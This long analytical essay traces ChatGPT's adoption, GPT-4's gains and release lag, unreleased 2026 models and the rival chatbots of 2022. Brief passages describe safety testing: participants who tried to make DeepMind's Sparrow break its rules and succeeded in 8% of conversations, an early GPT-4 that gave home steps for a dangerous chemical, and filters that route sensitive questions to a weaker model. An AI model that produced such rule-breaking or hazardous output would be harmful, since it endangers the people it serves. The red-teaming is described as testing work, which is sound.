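Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT's growth with how quickly American households took up earlier technologies such as electricity, the telephone and the microwave oven. The time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years for technologies of 1900 to around 17 for those of 2000. Extending the trends to 2022 gives about 8 years for a new technology to reach 10% of the population and about 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans as weekly users in just under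 two years and 30% about six months later, roughly four times faster than the trend.

Epoch AI considers the objection that ChatGPT's adoption should be measured from the release of GPT-3. That would add about two and a half years, but ChatGPT would still have reached 10% in little more than half the expected time. A more serious problem with the comparison is that people had to buy a microwave and find space for it, while ChatGPT was a free web page they could open on a computer they already owned. Epoch AI also compares individuals with households, and includes only technologies that eventually reached 70%, which excludes those that never spread as widely.

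ChatGPT's adoption outpaced all of these benchmarks, so it was a jump in any ordinary sense. Depending on the benchmark, it was about 4 to 146 times faster than expected, and the larger numbers come from the less suitable comparisons.

### Searches and surveys

Google Trends gives each term's search volume as a percentage of the highest point on the chart, and Google doesn't publish the number of searches. These percentages are meaningful only in comparison with other terms, so Stewart (2023), in the companion piece *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared AI with familiar subjects.

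From ChatGPT's launch to late February 2023, Americans searched for it more than for Taylor Swift. They searched for it about a third as much as for Wordle, an online word game, and roughly a ninth as much as they had searched for Wordle at its peak in the spring of 2022. Many people type a site's name into Google to get to it, so some of these searches reflect use rather than curiosity.

Searches for OpenAI rose more sharply. For most of the company's existence, Americans had searched for it less than for Blockbuster Video, a rental chain that closed in 2014. After the launch, searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold, to roughly the same level as searches for Samsung.

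Interest in AI as a whole rose less abruptly than interest in ChatGPT and its maker, OpenAI. For most of the previous decade, people worldwide searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. Searches then roughly tripled in less than a year, reaching the level of searches for birds. Stewart measures that rise from the announcement of DALL-E 2's test version, months before ChatGPT's release, so image generators probably started it. He could see no clear effect of either product on searches for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, which were still about as rare as searches for colonising the moon.

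In the same Pew survey of March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, about four times as many as had tried it. A large minority had never heard of it, three and a half months after the launch and well after newspapers had started reporting its record growth.

### Google, Microsoft and the first large sums

Businesses reacted before most of the public did. On 21 December 2022, three weeks after the launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Managers feared that people would ask a chatbot their questions instead of using Google's search page, and so would not see the advertisements there. ChatGPT was large enough to make this plausible. UBS estimated that it had as many visitors in January as Bing, Microsoft's 14-year-old search engine, had in December.

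Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft announced a version of Bing with a built-in OpenAI model. On 8 February, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. The fall reflected investors' fears, but it didn't add to spending on AI.

On 23 January, Microsoft announced a multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, which Hu describes as a mixture of cash and cloud computing. The Week's *How ChatGPT breathed new life into the internet search wars* puts it at $10 billion, ten times what Microsoft had invested in 2019. OpenAI was already raising money when ChatGPT launched, and Microsoft may have been paying mainly for the unreleased GPT-4, so ChatGPT may not have caused the deal, despite the timing. It is unlikely to have made the terms worse for OpenAI.

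Running the chatbot cost little by comparison. Thompson assumed 10 million users a day and four cents per user's conversation, which comes to $400,000 a day, or $12 million a month. Using UBS's figure of 13 million daily visitors raises the total to about $520,000 a day. Six months at Thompson's rate would cost $72 million, less than 1% of the reported investment. In February, OpenAI began to recover some of this with a $20 monthly subscription, after suggesting $42 a few weeks earlier.

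The first large sign of spending across the industry came from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run AI models. On 24 May 2023 it forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter ending in July. Analysts had expected a little over $7 billion, and the company's highest quarterly revenue until then was $8.3 billion. Nvidia attributed the increase to demand from data centres for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its shares rose 24% the next day.

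Almost six months after ChatGPT reached its first million users, Nvidia forecast revenue for the next three months that was about 50% above what analysts expected and about a third above its previous record. This is better evidence of a jump in investment than the Microsoft deal, because Nvidia's forecast depends on what many customers are ordering. However, Nvidia's revenue had fallen for much of 2022 as demand for its gaming chips dropped, so there was no steady trend to measure the jump against.

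## GPT-4: a larger technical step with a smaller public response

ChatGPT gave the public easy access to a model only a little more capable than its predecessors. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on the same chat page, but only to people who paid $20 a month. GPT-4 is therefore a rough control case, since ability rose sharply while access for most people stayed the same.

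OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on many tests. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-3.5 got 70.0% right and GPT-4 got 86.4%. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and GPT-4 scored 67.0%. On a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to admit lawyers, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298. OpenAI described this as a move from the bottom tenth of test-takers to the top tenth.

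The gains were uneven. In the AP exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, GPT-3.5 scored 1 out of 5 in calculus and GPT-4 scored 4, but both models scored 2 in English literature. One of the largest gains was on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where the score rose from 57.1% to 92.0%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data.

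The bar exam result became the most famous and was soon disputed. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traces the 90th percentile to a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates failed in July, and as a group they score well below the usual candidates. Against July candidates, GPT-4 ranked at about the 69th percentile overall, according to Tech Brew (2024), and around the 48th on the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion.

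This dispute is about which candidates GPT-4 should be compared with and doesn't affect the model's 85-point gain over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 would also rank lower against July candidates, below the 10th percentile, so the rise shrinks from 80 percentile points to between 59 and 69. Martínez himself calls the improvement an impressive leap.

On ordinary requests, people saw less of a difference. Raters compared unlabeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and API users, and preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of them. By the formula from InstructGPT's reward model, this is a lead of about 0.9, roughly half of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. OpenAI had also removed very short and very common prompts, on which the two models' answers probably differed least. Someone who mostly asked for birthday messages and recipes could easily have used both models without noticing much change.

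### The steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use a measure that, unlike a benchmark percentage, has no ceiling. They work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, and estimated the times for the rest. The tasks take people anywhere from 1 second to 30 hours. Picking a shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, for example, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes 8 hours. They then had AI models attempt the tasks and fitted this formula to each model's results:

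P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, estimates GPT-4's at 4 minutes. The horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025.

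| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2020 | March 2022 | March 2023 |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest next event) | 79.1% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| Time horizon | 8 seconds (from the trend) | 70 seconds (from the trend) | 4 minutes (measured) |

GPT-3's MMLU score comes from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the benchmark, and its other two scores come from Ouyang and colleagues. Both groups' prompts may have differed somewhat from OpenAI's later ones. The time horizons for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are estimated by counting back from GPT-4 at one doubling every 207 days. OpenAI had withdrawn both older models, so Kwa and colleagues could test only substitutes that the company advertised as equivalent. They trust the slope of their trend more than any single model's horizon.

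Scores on MMLU, DROP and HellaSwag rose faster per year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. The earlier step added more points on MMLU and DROP, but it took 22 months, compared with 12 for the later one. On HellaSwag, the later step also added more points. GPT-4 also removed a larger share of the remaining errors. On MMLU, the error rate fell by 47% from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 (from 56.1% to 30.0%) and by 55% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (to 13.6%).

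None of these benchmarks shows its largest gain at ChatGPT's release. Most of the gain up to GPT-3.5 probably came with code-davinci-002, eight months before ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model and the version trained with RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. If the same was true of GPT-3.5, the conversational training that produced ChatGPT added little to its score on a test like MMLU. That training did lead to answers people liked better, but none of the benchmarks in the table measures this.

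The estimated time horizons don't show which step was larger, because they assume steady growth from the start. The trend does fit the models at either end, since extending it back from GPT-4 to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, gives 1.6 seconds, close to the measured 2 seconds. GPT-4's own value of 4 minutes is less certain than it looks, because it falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where the 2026 re-analysis found a kink in the relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI.

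### Traffic after the release

Similarweb's estimates show no surge in visits to ChatGPT after GPT-4's release. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reached its preliminary peak with traffic down 10% in June* gives more than 1.5 billion visits for March 2023, and Verdict gives 1.75 billion for April, 1.8 billion for May and 1.6 billion for June. Visits therefore rose by at most a fifth between March and May. The number of visitors had more than doubled between December and January.

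ChatGPT's traffic fell for the first time in June, with visits down 9.7% and unique visitors down 5.7%, according to Similarweb. Its analyst David Carr thought the novelty was wearing off, while an analyst at RBC Capital Markets saw a demand for up-to-date information, according to Cyprus Mail (2023). *ChatGPT suddenly ‘isn’t booming anymore,’ Google A.I. researcher says* (Pastis, 2023) points to the school holidays. Some use may also have moved to OpenAI's new iPhone app, which the website figures exclude, although its downloads fell in June too.

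Most ChatGPT users never tried GPT-4, because free users still got GPT-3.5, so the smaller response doesn't show that the public was indifferent to a better model. Bing's chatbot offers a partial check because it was free and ran on GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed on the day of GPT-4's release. Engadget's *ChatGPT saw its first-ever user decline in June* reports that Bing's traffic surged between February and March, when the chatbot became available in public preview, then fell back nearly to its earlier level. The comparison is imperfect because people had to switch search engines to use the chatbot, but it suggests that a stronger free model was not enough to repeat ChatGPT's success in December.

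### Release lag

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after its initial training ended. During that time, OpenAI fine-tuned the model and had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. An early version gave one expert steps for making a dangerous chemical at home, but the released version refused. So the GPT-4 of August 2022 was roughly as knowledgeable as the released one but much less fit for public use.

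Because lags differ, the public sees models arrive at a different pace from the laboratory. If training of two models ends at t₁ and t₂, and their lags are L₁ and L₂, then

time between releases = (t₂ − t₁) + (L₂ − L₁).

OpenAI gives only rough dates, but if training ended on 28 February 2022 for the model behind ChatGPT and on 15 August for GPT-4, the two were finished 168 days apart. On those dates, the older model was released as ChatGPT 275 days after its training ended, and GPT-4 was released after 211 days, so most people saw the two generations only 104 days apart. If the delays had been equal, the public would have seen progress at the same pace as OpenAI did, only later.

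Laboratories also see many models that they never release. OpenAI trained a range of small ones with GPT-4's methods and used them to forecast GPT-4's loss. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power OpenAI used. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, and it proved very accurate.

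OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. For a given set of problems, the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly in proportion to C⁻ᵏ, where C is the computing power used in training and k is a positive constant. If k were 0.2 (an invented value) and a small model solved each problem in a set 5% of the time, its −log(pass rate) would be about 3.0. Training a model with a thousand times as much computing power would divide this by about 4, to 0.75, which is a pass rate of 47%. Anyone who had tried only these two models would think that a new ability had appeared, but a laboratory with several models in between could see the pass rate rise gradually.

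OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. Bigger models had tended to do worse on a test called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed that pattern. OpenAI saw GPT-4 as a more gradual advance than the public did, but it still encountered surprises, and it concedes that some abilities remain hard to predict.

The faster progress is, the more of it a release lag hides. If the time horizon doubles every D days and a laboratory releases its models after a lag of L days, the time horizon of its newest model can be up to 2^(L/D) times that of its last released one. GPT-4's lag was about 211 days, which gives a factor of 2 at 207 days per doubling. Kwa and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of 143 days from models released in 2024, and at that pace the same lag would give a factor of 2.8.

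### Unreleased models in 2026

Laboratories still have stronger models than the public can use. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations such as the US government because it could find security flaws in software, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with similar abilities under two names. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explains that Claude Fable 5, the public version, hands over to a weaker model when its filters detect questions about biology, chemistry or cyber security. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, only to selected organisations.

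That arrangement was still in place at the end of November. According to TrustList's directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations have to apply for the latest Mythos model, and Anthropic offers it to verified government security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). Most people are still waiting for access for advanced security work, though they have been able to use the same underlying model for most other purposes since June.

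OpenAI's mathematics model shows how quickly a gap can open. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that training began on 28 August 2026. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), agents running the model had solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids by 5 September. OpenAI announced the solution three days later. Two mathematicians working on a related problem raised concerns that OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work, which the company denies.

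In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, OpenAI released many more results and said it was "working to responsibly release" the model, without giving a date. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 to paying users, but TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2, and it's come a long way* does not link it to that model.

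In 2022, the public learned little about the unreleased GPT-4. OpenAI now publishes an unreleased model's results within days, but chooses which ones outsiders see. It has given statistics on how many problems the model attempted. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, of which there are thousands by OpenAI's count. Computers have checked the proofs of about 42% of the main results, and OpenAI withdrew three papers after experts found a significant error. Outsiders can check the proofs, but without access to the model they can't test how often it fails on their own problems.

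## Rival chatbots, and whether one would have broken through by early 2023

In the autumn of 2022, other companies besides OpenAI had unreleased chatbots. Google had LaMDA, its sister company DeepMind had Sparrow, and Anthropic had Claude. Meta and a start-up called Character.AI had already put chatbots on the web for free.

| Chatbot | Date | Parameters | Public access before ChatGPT | What happened to it |
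|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | None | LaMDA replaced it |
| LaMDA (Google) | January 2022 | 137 billion | Small trials | Became the basis of the first Bard |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | 175 billion | Free page for adults in the US | Attracted little use |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Summer 2022 | Unpublished | None | Launched in March 2023 |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022 | 70 billion | None | Never opened to the public |
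| Character.AI | September 2022 | Unpublished | Free page | Grew as a site for talking to invented characters |
| Galactica (Meta) | November 2022 | 120 billion | Free page | Meta closed the page after three days |

### Google's two chatbots

Google had a good chatbot four months before OpenAI presented GPT-3. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, which Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. A chatbot's score was the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the best of the other chatbots scored about 56%. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35%, because its replies made sense 70% of the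 time but were never specific.

Meena's score rose almost in a straight line as its perplexity fell. This result, which Google published in January 2020, was evidence that lowering the usual training loss also made a chatbot seem more human. But a reply could earn full marks without being true or useful. For example, if someone said they loved tennis, the chatbot could score well by replying that it can't get enough of Roger Federer.

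LaMDA was about 50 times larger. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) trained it for 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips. If each chip ran at 56.5% of a peak speed of 123 trillion operations a second, training took about 4,100 petaflop/s-days. That is slightly more than the 3,640 used for GPT-3, so Google wasn't behind for lack of computing power.

For each reply, LaMDA generated several candidates and discarded those that a classifier rated unsafe. It then used outside tools such as a search system to check claims, and chose the candidate with the highest predicted quality. The researchers also measured what they called groundedness:

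groundedness = replies whose claims an authoritative source supports / all replies that make claims about the outside world.

Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but had much less effect on groundedness or safety. Fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels improved both, though the model remained below human level on each.

LaMDA lacked ChatGPT's reinforcement learning, focus on practical tasks, and users. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) complained in *BlenderBot 3* that Google had released neither the models nor the data for Meena and LaMDA, so other researchers couldn't easily build on them. From August 2022, Google let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app, but only in a few narrow demonstrations.

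### Sparrow's rules and sources

Sparrow's training was closer to ChatGPT's. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind made it from its language model Chinchilla using RLHF. Participants compared replies, as is usual in RLHF. In a separate task, DeepMind gave each participant a rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, and asked them to make the chatbot break it. DeepMind trained an extra reward model on their verdicts to predict whether a reply broke a given rule. Reinforcement learning then pushed Sparrow towards replies that people preferred and away from those that broke any of its 23 rules.

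Sparrow could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do at launch. DeepMind formatted each conversation as a script in which "Search Query" was a character, like the user and the chatbot. In one version, the program ran a search if the model rated Search Query as more likely than the chatbot to speak next. Raters saw the search results beside the answer. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, they judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time.

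Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. That was a good result for a research project, but the same rate would be awkward for a famous company with a public chatbot. If a million people each had one conversation and one in a hundred tried to provoke the chatbot, about 800 would get a bad reply they could post online.

Sparrow was narrower than ChatGPT because DeepMind had trained it to answer factual questions and follow-ups, while ChatGPT also wrote poems and debugged code. Sparrow might still have attracted the public if DeepMind had released it. But in early 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was only considering a "private beta" sometime that year. VentureBeat's *Who will compete with ChatGPT* reports that he thought caution was right and wanted more work on features such as citing sources.

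### The chatbots that anyone could try

Meta was more willing to release its work. Shuster and colleagues argued that paid crowdworkers were expensive and might not want the same things as ordinary users, so researchers should put chatbots on the open web and learn from real conversations. Their BlenderBot 3 used one network to decide whether to search the web, write the query, take a passage from the results and compose a reply. It also saved notes about the conversation, so it might later bring up a black cat that the user had mentioned.

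BlenderBot 3 had as many parameters as GPT-3, but Meta trained its base model, OPT-175B, on a collection of roughly 180 billion tokens, while OpenAI used 300 billion for GPT-3. Meta then fine-tuned the chatbot on public collections of quiz questions, small talk and other dialogue. Glaese and colleagues point out that Meta used no reinforcement learning and asked users to judge each reply with a yes or no, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare several replies. In Meta's own tests, BlenderBot 3 clearly beat the other openly available chatbots, which suggests that those were weak in the summer of 2022. BlenderBot 3 was available only to adults in the United States, but that can't explain its failure, since there are more than 200 million of them.

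Galactica was a different kind of product, meant to summarise research, write scientific articles and answer technical questions. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the model scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, against 49.0% for OpenAI's latest GPT-3 model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 20.4%, while PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size, scored 8.8%.

Meta put Galactica online on 15 November 2022. According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), its team announced on 17 November that it had "paused the demo for now", though researchers could still request the models. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to the model's tendency to make things up, or to its underwhelming performance. Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the public's reaction, according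 to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI released a chatbot that also made things up. ChatGPT probably survived partly because OpenAI had promised less. A scientific reference tool that invents facts fails at its main job, but people could enjoy ChatGPT's poems and forgive its mistakes about history. ChatGPT had also been trained more to admit its limits. OpenAI had seen what happened to Meta and went ahead anyway, so the risk of public embarrassment evidently didn't deter every company equally.

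Character.AI was the product most like ChatGPT. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA before leaving Google. From September 2022, anyone could sign up for free and talk to a historical figure, a cartoon hero or a character of their own invention. The model was trained for dialogue and the site had a chat page, so Character.AI had every feature usually credited for ChatGPT's success more than two months before ChatGPT was released. It gained a devoted following but did not prompt a "code red" at Google, as ChatGPT did.

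Character.AI mainly lacked a practical purpose. The site warned users that everything the characters said was made up, which is fine for entertainment but hard to accept in a tool for debugging programs. Like BlenderBot 3's failure, Character.AI's experience suggests that a good dialogue model and a public website were not enough to produce ChatGPT's success.

### Claude

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when the company had roughly 50 employees. According to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei thought the model was far more powerful than anything he had seen. He decided to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing it, because he feared setting off a race to build larger and more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

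As far as outsiders can tell, the summer version of Claude lacked only a release. But the evidence comes from the people who built it, and I know of no independent test of that version. Anthropic ran a limited trial in January 2023, as WRAL TechWire noted, and launched Claude that March. By then Anthropic had worked on it for months more, so the released model is an uncertain guide to the one Amodei held back.

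Amodei later told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In a 2026 podcast, quoted by NDTV, he said the world had probably "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. The few months are his guess at how long holding Claude back delayed the race, which depends on what other companies would have done if Claude had come out first. If the rumour of an Anthropic chatbot did lead OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic had not released it.

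### The case for a breakthrough by March 2023

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a similar breakthrough would have needed another general-purpose assistant that was about as good, was free and open to anyone, and caught on with the public. The question is whether one was bound to appear by the end of March 2023.

The technical case that a rival chatbot would have broken through by early 2023 is strong. Researchers had been publishing RLHF methods since 2017, and the InstructGPT paper described most of the training method in March 2022. Anthropic had also published a method for training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, as Glaese and colleagues mention. By September, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a working assistant, and OpenAI had finished the initial training of GPT-4.

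Outsiders might also have built a rival on OpenAI's technology. Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. He couldn't remember whether GPT-3.5 was available there, but thought that if it was, a developer could have come fairly close by training the model over several rounds on its own answers, edited by people. From 28 November, a developer could have built a chat page on text-davinci-003 with less effort. At five cents a conversation, a million users having ten conversations each would have cost $500,000. Some investor would surely have covered that for a product growing as fast as ChatGPT, but nobody had succeeded with a chat page on text-davinci-002 in the previous eight months.

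Schulman has since made the bolder claim that a few people with full hindsight could have built something at GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. TeamDay credits the interview to Patel, apparently by mistake. The remark seems to come from a conversation held later, after Schulman had joined the company Thinking Machines. daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions* describes that conversation.

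According to TeamDay, Schulman supports this by pointing to nanoGPT, a program for training language models that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine. This is fairly weak evidence, since nanoGPT is best known for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2. Even if Schulman is right, his claim gives little reason to think a breakthrough was due by March 2023. It concerns people who already know which methods will work, and nobody in 2018 did. If a small team could have built such a model four years before ChatGPT and nobody did, then the fact that several laboratories could have released a rival in early 2023 doesn't show that one would have.

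### Reasons to doubt it

Large companies had reasons to wait. New Savanna's *Cage match in valley 2* (2023) quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. The investigation found that technology companies had moved slowly because they feared rogue chatbots and economic and legal trouble, and that these fears mattered less once ChatGPT was out. Google had to be especially careful because people trusted its search results and advertisers paid to appear beside them. An assistant that gave confident wrong answers could have damaged that business even if the public loved it.

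The people in charge also had little idea how much they stood to gain. OpenAI itself nearly shelved ChatGPT, and most of its staff expected a modest response. Meta had just released two more chatbots that brought their maker no benefit, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica. A Google manager who proposed a free chatbot in November 2022 would have had to explain why it would do better than Meta's.

Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If all laboratories wait, they gain time for safety work, but any one of them can win fame and customers by releasing first. The comparison implies that their restraint could easily break down. In 2022, though, nobody knew how large the reward for releasing first would be, and several companies thought it would be small,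 so the temptation was weaker than it became a few weeks later.

### An illustrative estimate

Let n be the number of laboratories that could make a comparable release, m the number of months, and p the chance that a given laboratory does it successfully in a given month. If all these chances are independent and constant, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × m).

Take four laboratories: Google (with DeepMind), Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI. December to March is four months, so n × m is 16.

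| Monthly chance for each laboratory | By the end of March 2023 | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 76% |

The answer for March 2023 depends almost entirely on p, which nobody knows. p is the chance that a laboratory releases a chatbot in a given month, multiplied by the chance that the chatbot catches on. If the first chance is 10% and the second is 30%, p is 3%. People who feel sure that a rival would have broken through may be thinking only of the chance of a release.

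The months before ChatGPT give a rough check. From August to November 2022, the four laboratories made three free public releases (BlenderBot 3, Character.AI and Galactica) in 16 laboratory-months, or about 19% a month each. None caught on as ChatGPT did, but three attempts are too few to conclude that the chance was zero. A common rule for such small numbers adds one success and one failure, which gives each release a one-in-five chance. Then p, the monthly chance that a given laboratory makes a successful release, is about 3.8%, and P, the chance that at least one would have done so by early 2023, is 46%. Starting the count in January 2022 adds seven months without a release and lowers P to 20%. However, Claude was probably a better assistant than any of the three, so its release would have had a better chance than one in five. I wouldn't rely on these figures for more than the conclusion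 that a breakthrough was well short of certain.

### Why independence fails

The laboratories watched the same events and had many of the same worries, so their decisions weren't independent. Suppose the whole industry is equally likely to be bold, with p at 18%, or cautious, with p at 2%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success by March is 96% in the bold case and 28% in the cautious one. That averages 62%, compared with 81% if the decisions were independent. Having four laboratories adds less to the chance of a success if a shared reason for caution could make them all hold back.

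A rumour that one company is about to release a chatbot can also make a release more likely, even if the rumour is false, because a rival may hurry to get there first, as OpenAI perhaps did. The value of p also changed over time. Galactica's failure probably lowered it at Meta for a while, and it would have risen everywhere as models improved.

The estimate also leaves out OpenAI, the company most likely to have made the breakthrough, since it already planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023. If q is the chance that OpenAI would have had a mass success by the end of March without ChatGPT, the overall chance is

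1 − (1 − q)(1 − P).

With q at 50% and P at 39%, this is 69%. A higher q is defensible, since GPT-4 was a much better model than the one behind ChatGPT. But OpenAI might have charged for GPT-4 from the start, as it later did, or taken longer to release it without feedback from ChatGPT's users. A breakthrough by March 2023 was probably more likely than not, mainly because of OpenAI's own plans, and the case for a breakthrough by a rival is much harder to make.

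### The releases of March 2023

Google and Anthropic both opened chatbots to outsiders in March 2023, within four months of ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that both companies already had the technology, since neither could have built a chatbot from nothing in that time. It is less clear evidence that a rival would have broken through without ChatGPT. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* draws a similar lesson from the three years after the launch, when competitors matched one another's breakthroughs within months.

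Rivals' activity in early 2023 is weak evidence of whether they would have released anything if ChatGPT had not come first. Amodei has explained that once someone else had released a chatbot and the race had begun, Anthropic could release its own. Google hurried Bard out after declaring its "code red". By February, The Star's *These are ChatGPT’s strongest competitors right now* (2023) described a growing number of companies trying to overtake OpenAI, and The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* mentions that the Chinese search company Baidu reportedly planned to add a chatbot to its search engine in March.

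A chatbot release by March 2023 is weak evidence that a company had intended one before ChatGPT appeared. Suppose a company that had always intended to release by March had a 95% chance of doing so after ChatGPT appeared, and a company with no such intention had an 80% chance because it changed its plans in response. If the two cases were equally likely at the start, seeing a release would raise the probability that the company had always intended it from 50% to only 95 / (95 + 80), or 54%. Plans or budgets that Google or Anthropic had approved before 30 November would be far better evidence. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had decided at the time to wait.

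The two releases were also more cautious than ChatGPT's. Google gave people access to Bard through a waiting list, at first only in the United States and Britain, and Anthropic initially aimed Claude at businesses. Neither drew a rush of users, but people already had ChatGPT by then, so it's impossible to say how either would have done if it had come first.

### Months and years

Over three years, the uncertainty about p matters much less. Even at 1% a month, the formula gives a 76% chance that at least one of the four would have succeeded, without counting OpenAI. The real chance was surely higher, because p would have risen as models became more useful and cheaper to run, and the number of laboratories would have grown. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Character.AI's had left Google, so a company that held its chatbot back risked losing researchers who would build their own. For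 nobody to succeed by the end of 2025, all these companies would have had to keep waiting or failing while their rivals' models improved. A popular AI assistant therefore seems to have been inevitable within a few years.

Without ChatGPT, the public might not have encountered the technology so suddenly. Google might have added a sentence or two of LaMDA's text to its search results, then a follow-up question, then a whole conversation, and reached a billion people without a memorable launch. Microsoft could have done something similar in Word. The technology would still have spread, perhaps to just as many people, but a million of them would not have discovered it in the same week.

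## Mosaic and the iPhone: earlier launches built on older technology

OpenAI built ChatGPT largely from technology it was already selling, but most of the public saw something new. Mosaic and the iPhone also relied on ideas that were years old. Mosaic, a 1993 browser, brought the web to people outside universities and laboratories, and the iPhone, released in 2007, made pocket computers common. IBM's Simon, a 1994 touchscreen phone, also relied on older ideas but failed.

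### Mosaic

The internet, which carries the web among other services, was growing quickly before most people had heard of either. In 1992 its main backbone, NSFNET, funded by the US National Science Foundation, linked more than 6,000 other networks, a third of them outside the United States, according to Living Internet's *Merit's History*. *Traffic stats show the transition is really happening!* (Horvath, 1995) reports traffic of 12 billion packets (small blocks of data) in January 1992, 24 billion in January 1993 and 45 billion in January 1994. Traffic roughly doubled each year, before and after Mosaic's release.

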